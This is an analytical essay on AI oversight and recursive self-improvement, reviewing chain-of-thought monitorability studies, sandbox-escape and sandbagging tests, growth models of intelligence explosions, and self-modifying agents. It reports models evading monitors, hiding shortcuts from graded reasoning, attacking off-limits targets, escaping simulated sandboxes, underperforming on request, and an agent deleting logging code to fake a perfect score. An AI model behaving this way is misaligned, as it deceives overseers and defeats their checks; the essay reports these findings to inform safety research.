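| Obeyed an instruction about its chain of thought | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier in simulated office work | 64% | 19% |
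| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in simulated workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Showed awareness of being tested in those coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The coding result is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it looks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the chain of thought. A model that wrote less about what it was doing could be flagged less often without behaving any better. But Astra also improved a great deal on tests that score the model's actions, such as attacking the planted target, so at least some of the improvement is in its behaviour and not just in how it describes that behaviour.

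It is less clear whether Astra behaves as well outside tests. When OpenAI set aside the coding tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this could only exclude tasks where a model had written down its suspicion. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in up to half of its samples, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. In AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

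OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but could not hide its reasoning on tasks that required it to reason in writing. The company therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour simple enough to need no written reasoning. However, AISI's mathematics result shows that this limit is changing, and work that one generation of models had to write out may fit inside the next generation's activations.

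### Is the architecture to blame?

In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki gave three causes for the decline, none of them a change of architecture. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

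The best test of this explanation so far is a paper that Pachocki co-wrote at his own company, OpenAI. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied what improves two abilities that make a model harder to monitor, reasoning without text and controlling the text it writes as it reasons. Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity, improved reasoning without text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

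That supports Pachocki's main point, because developers have been lowering perplexity for as long as they have made language models. Astra would probably have become harder to read even without looping. But the study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, so architecture plays a part. OpenAI's denial in the system card is also narrower than Pachocki's reply. OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but gave no such assurance about the mathematics Astra can do without one. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, similarly concludes that perplexity is strongly correlated with the ability to reason without text and that architecture can add to that ability.

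Pachocki's explanation is in one way more worrying than his critics'. Companies could agree not to use looping if that were the cause, but few would agree to stop improving their models' text prediction, which is the basis of most of what the models can do.

Researchers did not foresee all of this. In March 2026, an OpenAI study found that models had little control over their written reasoning, which OpenAI called good news, and that further training after the first stage reduced this control. In Astra, however, control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which software rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model.

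AISI's outlook on oversight worsened between May and December 2026. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts in *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless developers acted. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of that work, said that existing methods largely worked, although the researchers had identified more than twenty ways they could stop working. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

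The December findings extend beyond OpenAI. According to Phoenix Tech's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, and AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor in that test saw only the model's actions. Better access to written reasoning might have helped the monitor, but the result also suggests that developers cannot simply fall back on watching what models do. According to the same report, AISI put Astra's ability in unwritten mathematics at about 40 minutes, against 6 for the best earlier model it had tested. These figures differ somewhat from those in the system card, but the jump is similar in size.

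Some of the lost readability may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes an added stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The measure is mutual information, I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C), the amount by which reading the chain of thought C reduces the uncertainty H about the output Y. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. The method needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour, so it does not directly teach a model to satisfy a particular monitor. Nobody has yet shown that it would work on a model like Astra, which can often do without a chain of thought.

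A critical commentary on the system card, *Astra is hard to monitor*, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. This is a guess based on few data points. OpenAI similarly expects that, if later models lose as much monitorability as Astra did, it will soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems.

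### What happens when developers grade the text

OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model's chain of thought. Pachocki argues that training on results alone gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. A training run at Google showed what can happen when training also acts on the chain of thought.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, signs of shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model went on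 mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. By this rough calculation, the shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone relying on the text to count shortcuts would have concluded that the model was cheating slightly less, when it was cheating about a quarter more often.

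Grading the reasoning has also had milder results. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had raised. The two companies' results need not conflict, since their training may have put different amounts of pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make reasoning less monitorable.

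Direct grading probably does not explain Astra, because OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training did not include a significant amount of it. But OpenAI's November study found that training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over its chain of thought. This is relevant to the worry that flaws pass from one generation to the next, because text from an older system could make its successor harder to read without anyone intending it.

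### Can a model have abilities nobody has noticed?

Models were hard to measure even before the chain of thought. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, many of them at Google, described abilities they called emergent because they were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On some tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, performance stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. If abilities really appear this way, testing today's model is a poor way to predict what a slightly larger one will do.

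In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The score is then 0.1% when p is 0.5, 3% when p is 0.7, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Steady improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. Measures that gave credit for partly correct answers often showed no jump.

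This removed much of the mystery, but part of the practical problem remains. People usually care whether the whole answer is right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a ten-step attack fails if any step fails. A smooth underlying measure gives warning only if someone tracks it and knows how it relates to the ability that matters. Perplexity is one such measure, according to OpenAI's finding, and draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

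An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody tests for it. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any model available in October 2026, including Astra. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test did not yet exist. AISI had warned in May that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

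Even when a test exists, its result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the practical laboratory knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need. Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's expert standard of 80%. But Astra had refused to answer some questions fully, as OpenAI trains it to. Counting those refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. Astra's true ability is somewhere between the two scores, and as a precaution OpenAI treats the model as having crossed its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk.

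OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, because better prompting, more training or more time might bring out abilities the testers missed. Pachocki says it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable a model is as it overtakes people in more areas. He adds that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others. Test scores may therefore overstate a model's general ability while missing particular things it can do.

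A low test score is meaningless if the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier AISI report, says that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. OpenAI found in September that Astra was much better than Sol at covertly underperforming on request, and concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

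OpenAI's tests showed what Astra can do when told to, and AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. There is no sign that Astra held back on its own initiative. But OpenAI judged that Astra falls short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that judgement depends on how hard the model tried on the tests. Developers can trust a model's scores only if they trust that it is aligned, and they have less written reasoning from Astra to judge that by.

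## Could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

OpenAI's judgement that Astra falls short of its threshold for AI self-improvement matters because of a possible feedback loop. In the loop Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. That workforce could be very large. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what its customers now use.

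That many extra researchers would probably speed up AI research a great deal. Whether the research would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast good ideas run out. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, A rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

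In fully automated AI research, unlike in most fields, better technology would create more researchers, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Chan and colleagues therefore assume that E grows in proportion to A, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates, whereas progress slows if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

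Chan and colleagues take realistic values of λ and β from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which used historical data from three branches of AI research. The study's central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The 17 months would begin only once AI does all the research, which it does not yet do.

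A lower λ reverses the result. The table compares the published example with two variations that keep β at 1.01.

| | λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.90 (r = 0.89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 100% | 108% |
| Length of the ninth doubling | 16 days | 4.5 months | 8.3 months |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 56 months |
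| Pace after nine doublings, compared with the start | 11 times as fast | the same | half as fast |

Even in the last column, software becomes 512 times better in under five years. An r below 1 rules out runaway acceleration, but progress can still be fast for a long time before the slowdown becomes obvious.

The published λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect them to duplicate some work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) presents the same kind of model but limits λ to at most 1 because of this duplication. If β is 1.01 and λ is at most 1, then r is at most 0.99 and there is no explosion.

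One possible explanation is that the historical data come from years when computing power was also growing fast. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Other errors could make them too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial stage of training, and the model counts a better AI system only as a larger number of researchers, even though a single brilliant researcher may find something that any number of mediocre ones would miss.

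The 90% intervals for r in the three branches are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The central estimates favour an explosion, but two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the data are also compatible with no explosion.

### What could slow the loop

The equation already includes diminishing returns, but it leaves out four other obstacles that Chan and colleagues discuss. Any of these could slow progress even if r is above 1.

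Limited computing power is probably the most serious obstacle. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a larger workforce would have to share the same computers. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. More efficient training would not remove this limit, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and full-size runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some full-size results from very small experiments, and better prediction methods might let them avoid many large experiments.

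Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers address this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. This approach suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training method and measure the effect. It is less suited to biology, where experiments on living things are slow and expensive.

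Tasks that AI cannot yet do could also limit the speedup. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. That limit rises only as AI takes over more of the last tenth. A 2026 study by Davidson and colleagues found that an intelligence explosion was possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advanced fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

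Training also takes time. A large run can now last three months or more, but in the published example the third doubling of software quality already takes only 2.6 months. Developers could keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Why the time between generations matters

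Ord builds a theory around this last obstacle. A new system can't help to produce the next one until someone has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the time needed to go once round this loop the generation time. The standard equation instead treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped to produce the next.

In the published example with r = 1.39, the doubling times for software quality shorten so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. Nobody expects software quality to become infinite, but growth would be very steep for as long as the equation held. Ord shows that if each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, the curve cannot rise to infinity by any date, however much each generation improves on the last.

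Even shrinking generation times may not be enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years, because the total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds four. If the generations instead take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, so only finitely many can happen by any given date. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

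Even with a minimum generation time, progress could be dangerously fast. In the course of events Ord considers most plausible, growth is at first steadily exponential, at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens the generations, so growth accelerates. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes steady again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

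In the published example, the ninth doubling takes 16 days. If each generation still took three months by then, it would have to be about 56 times as good as the last to match the forecast. The final months of the 17-month forecast therefore deserve much less confidence than the first few.

Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion is under way. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but that would be consistent with many futures, including some in which growth soon levels off. Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which ranks players. Because that scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

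### How much AI research has AI taken over?

Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence of how much faster the company's research goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

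Chan and colleagues cite a more useful figure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

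AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. According to METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can do, that length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, AI would be able to do tasks that take people several months by mid-2028. But AI systems that do well on tests don't always do as well in real work. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which many AI-written code changes passed a standard test but weren't good enough for the projects to accept. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

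Asking staff how much AI helps them has not been a reliable substitute. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing, and earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

METR then carried out the most thorough outside assessment so far. A small team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing power. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the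 true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines results from many capability tests. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its competitors may tune their models more closely to the tests.

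METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic now makes an extra year of progress each year, and AI would account for about 0.8 of that extra year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Lorica also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

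Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

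The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in tone. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

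In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's doubling does not establish that. A company that adopts much better tools may work twice as fast and then stay at that speed, which so far would look the same as the beginning of an explosion. We also cannot infer the value of r from the doubling, because r describes research that AI does entirely by itself. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automation were not yet large enough to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching that level.

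### The case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad set out the most systematic objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of sustained acceleration in intelligence is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest. Physical limits eventually stop any growth. Thorstad adds that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

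His best-known example is the computer chip. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but the number of transistors rose more than a millionfold over the same period. If better chips had supplied researchers in proportion to their improvement, as the growth model assumes AI software would, the workforce would have grown far more than eighteenfold. An explosion can therefore continue even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

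Thorstad's point about linear improvement is also weaker than it looks, because the chess result depends on the Elo scale. His arguments about bottlenecks and the burden of proof are stronger. Even supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have only rough estimates of r and little data on the other obstacles.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) expects very rapid AI progress, but calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. For example, if each improvement in AI led to a further improvement only a tenth or a fifth as large, an initial gain of 10 points would bring another 1 or 2, then 0.1 or 0.4, and the total would never exceed about 11.1 or 12.5. The loop would add to progress, but most progress would still have to come from outside it.

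Naam gives several reasons to think the loop is weak. Real research is harder than the tests, and even when the figures for AI output are impressive, the gains in progress are much smaller. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November estimate is some evidence against that, though its lowest figure, 1.1, would mean very little acceleration. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

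In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. In the growth model, this is a claim that λ is low. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many AI researchers would make progress only ten times as fast. An explosion would then be possible only if β were below 0.5, about half the estimate that Chan and colleagues use.

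Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to AI development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. An intelligence explosion would require AI to keep improving itself without outside help, with larger gains each round and no loss of efficiency along the way. The essay casts doubt on all three conditions, but still predicts momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years.

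Eryk Salvaggio asks what signal would replace human judgement. His question points to another weakness, because the loop will improve whatever that signal measures. A fully automated loop might keep improving on its own tests without becoming more useful, and people who had stopped following the research could take a long time to notice.

The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks the debate may be the wrong way to approach AI safety. He had written in his introduction to Naam's first essay that "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" whether or not an explosion happens sooner. The growth model partly supports this, since software still improves 512-fold within five years when r is 0.89. But speed matters for safety even if AI ends up equally capable, because slower progress would give people years to examine systems that might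 otherwise arrive within months.

### Patel's replies

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. He had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that AI models lacked basic learning abilities, and he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos.

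Patel argues that an explosion could begin before AI is good at everything. AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, so AI may become very good at it early. The improvements it finds would then benefit other abilities. As evidence, Patel cites the history of the field. Researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, but it also proved good at generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming before they became useful elsewhere. Patel imagines AIs that do research compressing all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.

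Patel discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, similar to Salvaggio's, that he skips the hard part. She thinks the hard part is turning a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a measure that an AI system can pursue without gaming it, and then building the data and exercises to match. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as the error a model makes in predicting text it has never seen. Others would be how fast an AI system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

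Text prediction gives an automated researcher a clear target, but pursuing that target reduces safety, because improving prediction also improves models' ability to reason without writing anything down. The harder measures avoid the objection that the target is too narrow, since it would be difficult to rediscover general relativity by a trick. Even so, success at games and physics might not carry over to work that no computer can grade. Ord similarly argues that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off on tasks without them.

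On data, Patel cites his own study, which compared the text collections and model designs released between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expert knowledge of other subjects. If so, AI that could replace those researchers could also do much of the work on data. This is a good answer to the claim that data requires large numbers of human specialists, at least for initial training. It does not answer Naam's calculation, because the gains from this work may still shrink even if AI can do it.

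### What AI researchers expect

Researchers at the leading companies tend to find an explosion more plausible than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on the 25 interviews that Lermen cites, held in August and September 2025. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Participants mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five.

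Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics and other sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Company researchers also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for AI laboratories, and one student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The greater confidence of company researchers is hard to interpret, because their closeness to the technology and their financial interest both push them towards it.

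Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes the whole field, partly because even experts cannot recognise such ideas in advance. There is now somewhat less reason for that doubt, because Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI predicts more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. However, choosing well among existing ideas is easier than inventing a new approach.

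The interviews do not show what AI researchers in general believe, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews also predate most of the automation of 2026. Participants suggested signs that would change their minds, such as AI handling 40-hour projects alone or writing 10,000 lines of faultless code. One researcher at a nonprofit would look for AI that made AI researchers ten times as productive. A year later, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

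## Does opacity make an intelligence explosion more likely, or less?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, although nobody at the company can fully explain how the models work. Opacity has not stopped AI from speeding up AI research. It may even make an explosion more likely, because developers can move faster if they don't have to understand a system before improving it. But a system is also harder to improve when developers don't understand it, and an AI system that could not predict its successor's goals might have a reason not to build one. The evidence so far suggests that opacity does little to prevent rapid self-improvement and makes it easier for flaws to spread unnoticed.

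### Improvement by proof and by trial

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with one part that deals with its environment and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, or formal starting assumptions, about its hardware, code, environment and utility function, which scores how well it does. A typical utility function is the total reward the program can expect over the rest of its life.

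The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites until it proves that making one of them now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option to keep searching for something better, so the machine does not automatically make the first small improvement it finds.

If an AI had to prove that each change to itself was useful before making it, opacity would stop self-improvement. Developers know every weight in a language model, but nobody knows how to prove that changing those weights would make the model better at research. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a realistic machine cannot benefit from improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. A proof would also guarantee only that a rewrite serves the utility function people wrote,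 even if that function specifies the wrong goal.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model reads the log of a task the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent implements by editing its own Python code. The system then tests the new version on coding tasks. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weaker version may lead to a better one later.

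After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks when it ran in the original program and 59.5% in the improved one. The changes were mundane, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

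The system never changed the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because training takes so much computing power. Their experiment therefore shows that AI can improve the software around an opaque model, which is much easier than improving the model itself.

The system may have needed very little understanding even of its own code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the public logs to check whether edits fixed the failures that had prompted them. Of 145 edits, 12 did, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

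He then simulated the process with random edits that, on average, neither helped nor harmed. Selecting the better edits still raised the best score to a median of 51%, almost exactly what the real system achieved. He took the amount of random variation from the real system's runs, so the result shows only that blind variation and selection could have produced the gains.

Trial and error can improve a system that no one understands, but only if each trial is quick and inexpensive. One 80-round run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, whereas training a single leading model can take three months. No company could afford to try hundreds of random changes at that scale. Opacity may therefore slow progress most where experiments are slow and expensive, unless researchers can learn enough from small ones.

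Selecting by score also rewards cheating. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to try to stop Claude from inventing the results of tools it had not used. In one case, Claude reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the program log markers whenever a tool ran. If Claude's own text contained those markers, Claude was imitating a tool.

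One agent got a perfect score after only two edits by removing the code that logged the markers. It had been told not to change the markers, and the original fault remained. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when agents could see the functions. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

The researchers could see what had happened because the edit was a few lines of Python. If a model had learned a similar trick in training, the change would be spread across a vast number of weights. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could make a system's code too complex to follow, though they found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents. The researchers kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*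 (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents also let AI edit the procedure for making modifications.

### Subliminal learning

Flaws can reach a successor through text that an older model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on traits it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for an animal, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers that broke a strict format, which removed between 23% and 38% of the data, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student acquired the teacher's preference from the numbers alone. They found the same effect when they used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

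In those experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, or at least start out behaving alike. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. In a simplified version, the two models start with identical weights, and giving the teacher its trait shifts its weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J measures how much each weight affects the output. Training the student to copy the teacher shifts the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small step size. The overlap between the two shifts (their dot product) is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative.

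So copying the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, never pushes the student's weights away from the trait and usually pushes them towards it. This guarantee doesn't hold if the two models start with different weights, because the same change in weights may affect each model differently.

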